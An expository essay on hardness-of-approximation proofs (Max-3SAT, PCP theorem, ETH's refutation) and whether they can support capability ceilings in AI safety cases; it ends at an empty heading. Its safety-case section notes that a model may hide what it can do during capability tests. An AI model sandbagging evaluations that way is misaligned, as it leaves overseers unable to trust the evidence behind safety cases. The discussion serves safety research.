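# Gaps between hardness proofs and approximation algorithms, and what they imply for limits on AI capabilities

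## Approximation ratios and proofs of hardness

An approximation algorithm quickly finds a solution to an optimization problem, with a guarantee on how far that solution can be from the best one. Computer scientists have designed such algorithms since the 1960s for scheduling, routing, network design and hundreds of other tasks where finding the best solution seems to take impossibly long. Research on hardness of approximation studies the limits of these algorithms by proving that no fast algorithm can guarantee a solution closer to the best than some stated factor. Nearly all of these proofs assume P ≠ NP, the unproved but widely held belief that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. For some problems, the best known algorithm achieves exactly the factor that the strongest proof allows, but for many others there is a gap between the two, which can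 be large.

A limit on every fast algorithm also applies to every AI system that runs fast on an ordinary computer. This makes hardness proofs an attractive basis for a safety argument of the form "no AI can do better than this". How much they can support such an argument depends on exactly what they prove, which is easiest to see from how they work.

### Problems, instances and fast algorithms

In an optimization problem, the task is to find the best allowed solution by some measure, such as cost. An instance is one specific input. In the travelling salesman problem, an instance is a list of cities and the distances between them, the allowed solutions are the round trips that visit every city once, and the measure is total length. The value of the best solution is called the optimum, written OPT.

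An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theory counts such algorithms as fast. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many steps for any computer to finish in practice. Because n⁵⁰ also counts as polynomial, a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists rules out many slow algorithms as well as the practical ones.

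P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 km?" belongs to NP, because the tour is the proof. Everything in P is also in NP, and nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that converts every input of A into an input of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, which converts the input and then runs the algorithm for B. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would imply P = NP. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Trevisan, 2004) gives these standard definitions more formally.

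### The approximation ratio

An algorithm for a minimization problem has approximation ratio r if, on every instance, the value of its solution is at most r × OPT, where OPT is the optimal value. For a maximization problem, the value must be at least OPT / r. In both cases r is at least 1, and a ratio of 1 means the solution is always optimal. Many authors state maximization results as a fraction of the optimum, so a ratio of 8/7 is equivalent to a guarantee of 7/8.

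An approximation ratio must hold on every instance, so an algorithm that finds the optimum on almost all inputs but does terribly on a few has a terrible ratio.

An algorithm can be proved to come within a guaranteed ratio of the optimum even when the optimum itself is too hard to compute. Harsha and Charikar (2010) give examples in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, a set of tutorial notes. One is the metric travelling salesman problem, in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The proof compares the best tour and the algorithm's tour with the shortest network of links that connects all the cities, which is easy to compute. That network is no longer than the best tour, because deleting one leg of the tour leaves a connecting network. Walking around the network, using each link twice and skipping cities already visited, gives a tour of at most twice the network's length, and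 hence at most twice OPT. In 1976 Christofides improved the ratio from 2 to 3/2 by adding a short matching, which pairs up certain cities, instead of doubling every link.

### Max-3SAT and the 7/8 threshold

Max-3SAT is a clear example. An instance consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x or y or not z", each of which joins three different variables, possibly negated. The task is to choose values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Deciding whether some choice satisfies all of them is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

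Suppose we set every variable by tossing a coin. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so each clause holds with probability 7/8. Averages add up even when clauses share variables, so with m clauses we expect to satisfy 7m/8. Since OPT is at most m, this is at least 7/8 of OPT on average.

A fast algorithm can satisfy at least 7m/8 clauses without relying on chance. It sets the variables one at a time. For each, it computes the expected number of satisfied clauses with that variable true and the remaining ones random, does the same for false, and keeps the value with the higher expectation. The expectation before each choice is the average of these two, so the choice never lowers it. Once every variable is set, the expectation equals the actual number of satisfied clauses, which is therefore at least 7m/8.

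For some formulas, 7/8 is the best possible. If a formula consists of the eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each pattern of negations, every assignment breaks exactly one clause. When a formula's optimum is well above 7/8, the coin-tossing method may fall well short of it.

Johnson analysed this algorithm in 1974. Håstad, in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001), proved that its guarantee is the best possible, in the sense that guaranteeing a share of 7/8 + ε of the optimum is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. The result holds even for satisfiable formulas, because it is NP-hard to distinguish them from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a share of 7/8 + ε of the clauses. It also covers algorithms that estimate the optimum without producing an assignment.

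### How a lower bound is made

An ordinary reduction is not enough to prove a result like this. Cook's theorem, the original proof that satisfiability is NP-hard, converts any NP question into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes". But Trevisan explains that even when the answer is "no", it is easy to find an assignment that satisfies every clause except one. With a million clauses, the "yes" optimum is 1,000,000 and the "no" optimum is 999,999. An algorithm with a ratio of 1.01 cannot distinguish the two cases, so the reduction rules out exact algorithms but almost no approximation algorithms.

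The proof needs a gap-producing reduction, which pushes the optimums of "yes" and "no" instances far apart. (This gap is different from the one between algorithms and lower bounds.) Suppose a reduction turns every "yes" input into a formula whose clauses can all be satisfied together, and every "no" input into one where at most 88% can. An algorithm that guarantees 89% of the optimum would satisfy at least 89% of the clauses in a "yes" formula, but at most 88% in a "no" formula. Counting the satisfied clauses would therefore answer the original NP-hard question, so no fast algorithm can give that guarantee unless P = NP. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme for minimization in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. If "yes" instances have an optimum of at most A and "no" instances have one of at least B, the reduction rules out every ratio below B/A.

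Sometimes an ordinary NP-hardness reduction already produces such a separation. *Hardness of Approximation* (Ngo, 2006) gives the general travelling salesman problem, where distances can be arbitrary, as the extreme case. It is NP-hard to decide whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once using only existing roads. The reduction assigns length 0 to each existing road and length 1 to each pair of towns with no road between them. The shortest tour then has length 0 if such a trip exists and at least 1 if it doesn't. Because any multiple of 0 is 0, an algorithm with any finite approximation ratio would have to find a tour of length 0 whenever one exists. That would solve the original NP-hard problem, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a finite ratio unless P = NP.

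Most problems offer no such shortcut, and until about 1990 researchers could prove very little about them. That changed in the early 1990s, when Arora, Safra, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy established the PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") in two papers. By this theorem, every NP question has a format for written proofs that the answer is "yes", which a checker can test by random spot checks, reading only a constant number of bits however long the proof is. If the answer is "yes", some proof passes every time, and if it is "no", every purported proof fails at least half the time. The checker needs so few coin tosses that one can list all their possible outcomes in polynomial time.

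That list yields the separation. Let q be the number of bits the checker reads, with each bit of the proof as a variable. Each outcome of the coins gives one condition on q variables, which can be written as at most q × 2^q clauses of three. For a "yes" input, some assignment satisfies all the clauses. For a "no" input, every assignment breaks at least half the conditions, and each broken condition breaks at least one clause, so at least 1/(2q × 2^q) of the clauses fail. For q = 10, that is one clause in 20,480. This share does not shrink as the formula grows, which is enough to rule out approximation arbitrarily close to perfect. Trevisan also proves the converse, that any reduction creating a fixed separation of this kind for Max-3SAT would imply the PCP theorem.

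Håstad got from a tiny share to the exact threshold by studying systems of equations. Each equation involves three variables and requires, say, that an even number of them be true. Random values satisfy half the equations. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all equations can hold from systems in which barely more than half can. This result carries over to Max-3SAT by replacing each equation with four clauses, each of which forbids one of the four patterns with an odd number of true variables. Values that satisfy an equation satisfy all four of its clauses, and values that break it satisfy three. Systems in which nearly all equations can hold therefore become formulas in which nearly every clause can hold, while for the other systems the best share of clauses is about ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 7/8.

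The proofs are about as secure as mathematics gets. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checker to about a page of pseudocode, and there is a version of its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a related hardness statement from 2002, also contains proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations. Doubts about the basic 7/8 bound are therefore better directed at its assumption, P ≠ NP, and its scope.

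### Achieved, open and excluded ranges

Algorithms and lower bounds divide the possible solution qualities into three ranges. The achieved range contains the qualities that a known fast algorithm guarantees, and the excluded range contains those that a lower bound rules out. The open range lies between them, and its width is the gap. Max-3SAT has no open range, but the metric travelling salesman problem has a wide one. For the latter, *Classifying Approximation Algorithms* (2021) lists an algorithm with a ratio just under 3/2 and a lower bound of 123/122, or about 1.008.

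```
Max-3SAT: guaranteed share of the optimum

0                                        7/8          1
|----------------- achieved --------------|- excluded -|


Metric travelling salesman: tour length / shortest tour
(not to scale)

1        123/122                         3/2
|- excluded -|----------- open -----------|- achieved -->
```

An open range can shrink through better algorithms or stronger lower bounds, and for Max-3SAT only the lower bounds improved after 1974. The algorithm's guarantee stayed at 87.5% from that year on. As Håstad recounts, the first explicit lower bound, in 1993, excluded only guarantees above 93/94, or 98.9%, and needed a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Later work brought that figure down to 65/66 and then to 77/80, or 96.25%, before Håstad lowered it to 87.5%. If P ≠ NP, no better algorithm could have filled any of the more than ten percentage points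 still open in 1994, though someone looking at the problem then might well have expected one to.

### What a lower bound covers

Håstad's theorem applies to all polynomial-time algorithms, including undiscovered ones. An AI system on a computer is an algorithm, however it was trained, because its weights, the code that runs them and the tools it calls form one program. If such a system could guarantee 88% of the optimum on every Max-3SAT instance in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

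AI systems usually make random choices, and extending the hardness results to randomized algorithms takes a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, though Trevisan calls its failure "extremely unlikely". A developer who trained a new, larger model for each input size would not be running a single algorithm, and ruling out that approach also takes a stronger assumption, which most complexity theorists also accept. Quantum computers may be an exception on some problems. In a Leiden bachelor thesis, Remmerswaal (2026) gives a detailed proof that, if factoring whole numbers is hard for classical computers, there is an optimization problem on which a fast quantum algorithm guarantees 99% while no fast classical one can guarantee 7/8 + 0.01. The proof shows only that one such problem exists, so it gives no reason to expect quantum computers to pass 7/8 on Max-3SAT in general.

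What a lower bound of this kind leaves out matters more in practice. It is a worst-case result, so it implies only that every fast algorithm falls short on some instances, and the formulas people want to solve may all be easy. It cannot apply to a single instance, because for any one formula there is a short, fast program that prints the best assignment, and the only difficulty is finding that program.

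A hardness proof also doesn't rule out solving small inputs exactly. A formula with 30 variables has about a billion assignments, and an ordinary computer can try them all to find the optimum. "Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows in the long run, and an algorithm with slower growth may only become faster at enormous input sizes. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables) in October 2026 are an example. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated when the proved running time of Anthropic's version starts to beat older methods at counting satisfying assignments, for formulas with as many clauses as variables. The crossover was at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰, which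 is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

Finally, a bound against polynomial-time algorithms does not exclude slower ones. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap?*, stress this point about the PCP theorem, because an attack on encryption can take more than polynomial time and still succeed. Exhaustive search solves Max-3SAT exactly in exponential time, and Majdoddin shows that a variant of Anthropic's method does so in slightly less, 2 to the power of O(m/√log m) for m clauses. Further speedups are probably small. Brunner and colleagues assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990, is weaker than the refuted assumption, and says that satisfiability takes nearly exponential time. If it holds, then for some fixed share below 100%, which they leave unspecified, no algorithm can guarantee that share of the optimum within 2 to the power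 of m^c steps, for any fixed c below 1.

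## Stating a capability ceiling as a claim that can be checked

A capability ceiling is a claimed upper limit on how well any AI system can do a task. Several writers have argued for such ceilings from computational complexity, but they rarely state the whole claim, which makes it hard to tell whether they are right. A complete claim has the form "no system with resources R reaches quality t on instances from D before date T".

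R is the set of limits on the system, such as running time, money, training data or the type of computer. The quality t can be an approximation ratio, a share of the optimum or a test score. D is the set of instances, including their sizes and how often each one comes up, and T is the date until which the ceiling should hold. Once all four are specified, anyone can refute the claim by building a system within R that reaches t on instances from D before T. If one is left open, a defender of the claim can still reply that the system used too much computing power or that the instances were too easy.

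The claim must also specify whether a system has to reach t on every instance or only on most of them. If it has to succeed on every instance, the ceiling holds even if the system fails only once. But a safety argument usually needs systems to fail on nearly all the instances where success would do harm.

Håstad's theorem on Max-3SAT is an example of a complete claim. R is polynomial time, t is any fixed share of the optimum above 7/8, and D is the set of all formulas. The system must reach t on every formula in D, and the claim has no end date if P ≠ NP. But R describes only how running time grows with formula size, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many hours or dollars it takes to beat 7/8 on a formula with 500 variables.

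Arguments against human-level AI differ a lot in their choice of R. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by the limit they invoke. Four groups argue that human-level language might be uncomputable, take too much computing time, take too much data to learn, or exceed what language models can represent. A fifth group holds that producing language isn't computation at all, and its arguments are hard to state formally. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue from outside complexity theory. They hold that human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. Their central claim is that no model will ever achieve cognitive behaviour in open-ended environments. This claim allows any R and has no end date, but it doesn't include a t by which one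 could recognise a counterexample.

### Hardness as a limit on everyday tasks

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, wants complexity theory to replace intuition in debates about what AI can do. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), he objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", compute bounds on it or test for it. Hardness has an exact definition, and it limits every program, however clever. His examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Adams concludes that such problems will constrain a superintelligence much as they constrain people. He also thinks that anyone who proposes extreme measures against AI, such as nationalising the industry, should first offer an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

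R and T are clear enough here. R is polynomial time, and T has no end date if P ≠ NP. But Adams doesn't discuss t, and all three examples require a perfect answer. If we accept a slightly worse answer, the ceiling can disappear. In the bag example, a fast algorithm gets within 1% of the best total value, or within any other fixed percentage. It rounds the items' values coarsely, which leaves few enough possible totals to tabulate them all.

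Adams doesn't specify D either. NP-hardness concerns all possible inputs, and no theorem uses it to prove the essay's claim that our natural objectives are "boxed in on all sides by hard problems", so this step is still an intuition by the standard Adams sets for others.

A forum post, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, applies the same idea to daily life. It lists scheduling meetings, seating wedding guests, packing suitcases and planning errands as NP-hard problems that even superhuman AI will struggle with. The post comes closer than Adams to stating R as a budget. It notes that language models give better answers when they spend more computation on thinking, but each further gain requires doubling the spending, and a user can afford only so many doublings.

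D is again the problem, because the post's examples are tiny. One is an afternoon of eight errands, which can be done in 40,320 orders. A laptop can check them all in well under a second, so the claim "no program finds the shortest route through eight stops in a second" is false. Fifteen stops have about 1.3 trillion orders, as the post points out. Checking them all at a billion per second takes about 22 minutes, and a method from the 1960s, which stores the best way to cover each subset of the stops, needs only about 7 million steps. Another example, finding a time when a dozen people can meet, isn't hard at any size. A 40-hour week has 80 half-hour slots, and checking each slot against 12 diaries takes 960 look-ups. Fitting many meetings with overlapping guests into one week can be NP-hard, but the post doesn't say how many meetings would make the problem difficult for a computer to solve.

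Readers objected that a language model can recognise such a problem and hand it to specialised software, whose answer will be good enough. In reply, the post's author mostly agreed with an essay in which the writer Gwern argues against complexity ceilings, and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances". This claim is much weaker than the post's and doesn't specify the circumstances.

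Whether hardness limits anyone in practice seems to depend on the task, so a ceiling has to name one. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from 2023, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because an AI facing one particular instance can exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximation or find a way around the problem altogether. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling with no stated D, but the claim goes too far. Even the post's author, in the comments, expects some encryption to withstand a superintelligence. Similarly, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog, says that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits that people would expect from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken.

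### A theorem about learning to be human

Adams and the forum post rely on existing theorems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a new one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), and conclude from it that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours with which people respond to them. A situation s is a string of n bits. There is a finite set B of possible behaviours, and a smaller set B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

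Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program certainly exists.

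By the theorem, no polynomial-time method can do this. The proof uses the same device as the lower bounds for Max-3SAT, a pair of cases with widely separated optimums. The underlying problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a size limit k. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
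- No program of size at most k is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), for a fixed c between 0 and 1, which for large n is hardly better than a coin toss.

Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. We can feed it the samples and measure how well the program it produces predicts fresh ones, then repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will eventually produce a program that clearly beats a coin toss. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can beat a coin toss by a noticeable margin. We could therefore use the best score to tell the cases apart quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

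Because the theorem holds under such generous conditions, van Rooij and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They call existing AI systems "decoys" whose errors can't stay small, and they consider a human-like system astronomically unlikely within "the next few decades or so". Van Rooij and Guest write in a later paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, that the sun will die out before anyone builds one.

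### The change of distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that D changes meaning partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the task description, but in the proof the learning method must handle any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be anything an efficient process can generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those other distributions. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

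The proof does work if D can be any efficiently generated distribution. But then it shows only that some functions are easy to compute yet impossible to learn quickly from examples, which, as Guerzhoy points out, was already well known. The proof uses nothing about people. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, every step still holds, and the conclusion is that no computer can learn to label these photographs, a task neural networks have done well since 2012. The same proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or brighter than medium grey.

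This objection seems to defeat the conclusion about human-like AI, though not the theorem. Cleaner data and a lower target make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary distribution may make it far harder, so the result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The low target also counts against the conclusion, because language models already meet it for text by predicting the next word of human text far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations and expect failure as n grows, but they don't say at what n failure should begin.

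Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has. Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can follow algorithms whose output looks random to anyone without the key. However, people usually work through such algorithms on paper, and if the intermediate steps or the code are in the training data, learning may become easy. If the key is secret, prediction is impossible, but for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods' built-in biases towards certain patterns, which may happen to suit the data. Such biases explain much of the success of image-recognition networks.

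In a 2026 paper, Blanc, Koch and colleagues construct a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn if the examples may follow any distribution, but only polynomial time if an efficient process must generate them. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about Dr. Ingenia, whose proof already uses only efficiently generated distributions. But it shows that restricting the distribution D can make an infeasible learning task feasible, and human behaviour is a much narrower choice of D than "anything an efficient process can generate".

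None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. The later taxonomy adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, their appearance on Earth would have been exponentially unlikely, unless P = NP. A simpler explanation is that evolution faced one particular problem, which needn't have been among the hardest of its type. An AI developer also faces one particular problem, which needn't be among the hardest either.

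The table sets out the four parts of each argument.

| Argument | R | t | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Polynomial time | Unstated; the examples ask for perfect answers | Unstated | None, if P ≠ NP |
| *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* | Less than exponential time; no figure | "Good enough" or optimal; no figure | Everyday plans; no minimum size | Unstated |
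| Van Rooij and colleagues, theorem | Polynomial time, any learning method | Slightly better than chance | Any efficiently generated distribution | None, if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, conclusion | Any feasible amount; no figure | Human-like behaviour | Human behaviour, without a mathematical definition | "The next few decades or so" |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Unlimited | Cognitive behaviour; no measure | Open-ended environments | None |

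The theorem's target is also a strange one for safety purposes, because a system could be superb at finding security flaws while being nothing like a person. Van Rooij and Guest concede in a footnote that AI may match people on well-circumscribed tasks, and finding a security flaw in a given program is such a task.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A developer who wants to rely on a ceiling would put it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm if the developer deploys it in a particular setting. Six British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI and distinguished four types of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible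 AI advisers judge it safe. A capability ceiling supports the first of these arguments.

Such an argument begins with a red team, a group that looks for ways the system or its users could do harm. For each way, the team designs a proxy task that is safe to test and that the system should have to master before it could do the harm. One example is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. The developer then tries to get the system to pass, including by fine-tuning, which here means training it further on human demonstrations of the task. If it still fails, the developer must also argue that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there, that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies, and that the system won't acquire the ability during the deployment window, which is the period it will operate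 before evaluators have to look at it again.

This scheme has all four parts of a ceiling. R includes fine-tuning, add-on software and substantial computing power, because the argument has to hold even if anyone can run the system without restrictions. The pass mark on the proxy task is t, D is the set of strategies the red team found, and T is the end of the deployment window.

The evidence comes from tests of the model, and tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may do far better with a different prompt, hide what it can do, or improve with better software around it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to demonstrate a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the task. They expect this to get harder over time because an AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably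 have some dangerous abilities, so they rate capability tests as strong evidence for today's systems but weak for very powerful ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that early safety cases will rest mostly on what the model cannot do and that later ones will not. Anthropic ran into this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would give substantial help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction.

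A hardness theorem could replace the tests where they are weakest. It covers every algorithm within R, so it applies even if the model is hiding something, someone finds a better prompt, or the model learns more after its release. The theorem would also still apply as models improve, so an inability argument based on one could in principle work even for very powerful systems.

It would not help with the red team's part of the argument. Someone still has to show that the system can't do harm without solving the hard problem. An attacker who can't compute the best plan may do plenty of damage with a mediocre one. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. That figure must cover more than the chance that P = NP. It must also cover the chance that the dangerous instances are easy, which a worst-case theorem does not estimate.

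Adams also suggests, more practically, building obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do for codebreakers. In a safety case, this would be an argument from control. One clear advantage over a claim of inability is that the developer chooses the problem and generates the instances, and so knows what D is.

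## Checking what the lower bound assumes

A safety case that uses a hardness theorem in place of capability tests also depends on the theorem's assumption. If the assumption is false, the theorem doesn't establish any limit on what algorithms can do, even if its proof is correct. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which hundreds of published lower bounds had assumed. Håstad's bound for Max-3SAT was unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

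### Assumptions in order of strength

Ideally, a lower bound would assume nothing unproved, but mathematicians are nowhere near proving useful bounds of this kind for general computers. The natural approach is to study circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. Any program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with about T log T gates, so a problem that needs huge circuits also needs a lot of time. Yet nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs more gates than a fixed multiple of its input length, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out. That paper avoids assumptions by considering only circuits of constant depth, in which a signal passes through a fixed number of gates however long the input is. An AI system can run any program, so a limit on its capabilities can't rest on a bound for such restricted circuits.

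Bounds that could support a ceiling therefore start from an unproved assumption, usually about 3-SAT. In the table, n is the number of variables, and k-SAT is the version of the problem with at most k variables per clause. A running time is subexponential, written 2^o(n), if its exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

| Assumption | Exact statement | Status in December 2026 |
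|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | For every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) | Open |
| ETH | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case | False |
| Gap-ETH | For some δ > 0, no algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which at most a share of 1 − δ of the clauses can hold, in time 2^o(n) | False |
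| Strong ETH (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n) | False |

ETH implies SH, which implies P ≠ NP, while Gap-ETH and SETH each imply ETH. A bound that needs only P ≠ NP therefore still holds if every assumption below P ≠ NP in the table is false. The 1990 version of SH uses the length of the formula instead of the number of variables, but Brunner and colleagues prove the two versions equivalent. Other authors call the version in the table Weak ETH or Almost-ETH.

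A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT refutes both ETH and Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable can also distinguish satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable. The October algorithms solve k-SAT in subexponential time for every fixed k, which refutes SETH directly. For each k, the running time is below 2^(n/2) once n is large enough, so no k meets SETH's requirement for ε = ½.

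### The refutation of October 2026

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. Every known 3-SAT algorithm then took exponential time, though the better ones had a smaller exponent than exhaustive search. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). Later methods lowered the 0.69. Under ETH, no method can lower it below some fixed positive number.

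An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own algorithm on 26 October. Both count all the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. The running time is a polynomial multiplied by

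2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, with natural logarithms, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables, 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.07n for 10^10,000. The coefficient of n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly, but this is still enough to refute ETH.

Both companies also produced Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker running time than its paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result and that its bound is still subexponential.

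Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs that give somewhat slower algorithms. Kintali gives a separate algorithm for each ε > 0, which runs in 2^(εn) time times a polynomial. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that this is enough to refute ETH in its original form, where one constant c must hold for every algorithm. The OpenAI and Anthropic results are slightly stronger because each gives a single algorithm whose exponent, as a fraction of n, keeps shrinking as n grows.

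### How the algorithms avoid exhaustive search

Suppose a formula's 100 variables form two groups of 50, and no clause involves both groups. We can then count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the results, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because their clauses connect all the variables. The method in the main text of OpenAI's paper changes the formula gradually until it does split, then works back to the count for the original formula.

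*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates this with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both: the four where y is true, and the one where y is false and x and z are true. The clauses share y, so we can't count them separately.

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace each clause "a or b" by the expression 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives 5.
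2. In the second clause only, replace y by (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we can vary. The sum is now 5 − 2T. At T = 0 we have the original formula, and at T = 1 the second clause has become "z or z", so y no longer connects the clauses. The pair x, y has three satisfying assignments and z has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Since the sum is a straight line in T, its value and slope at T = 1 determine its value at T = 0. The value is 3 and the slope is −2, so the original count is 3 + 2 = 5.

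For a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of high degree in T. The algorithm computes its value and several of its derivatives at points where the formula splits. To keep the degree low, it first uses a standard technique, sparsification, to replace the formula with many formulas that have few clauses, and copies variables so that none appears in more than three clauses.

The real algorithm needs a lot of computation for two reasons. First, no value of T can cut every link in a hard formula, so the groups still share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of them. Second, the formula splits only at the chosen values of T, not near them, so the derivatives have to be computed separately, and the computation this takes grows quickly with the number of derivatives.

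OpenAI's construction keeps both quantities small while using r groups of variables, where r is about √log n / (log log n)². Each group has at most 2n/r variables, so searching one takes at most 2^(2n/r) steps. This is subexponential because r grows without limit. OpenAI gets its best running time from another method, described in an appendix, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

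Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network of tables. In Majdoddin's description, there are K tables, and each pair shares a string of bits. The algorithm must multiply the matching entries of all the tables and add up the products over every setting of the strings. It rewrites the requirement that two tables agree on their string as a sum of positive and negative terms that take less computation to evaluate. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each additional level squares the number of tables, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2. The exponent therefore falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which is why the running time contains a square root.

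### What changes in practice

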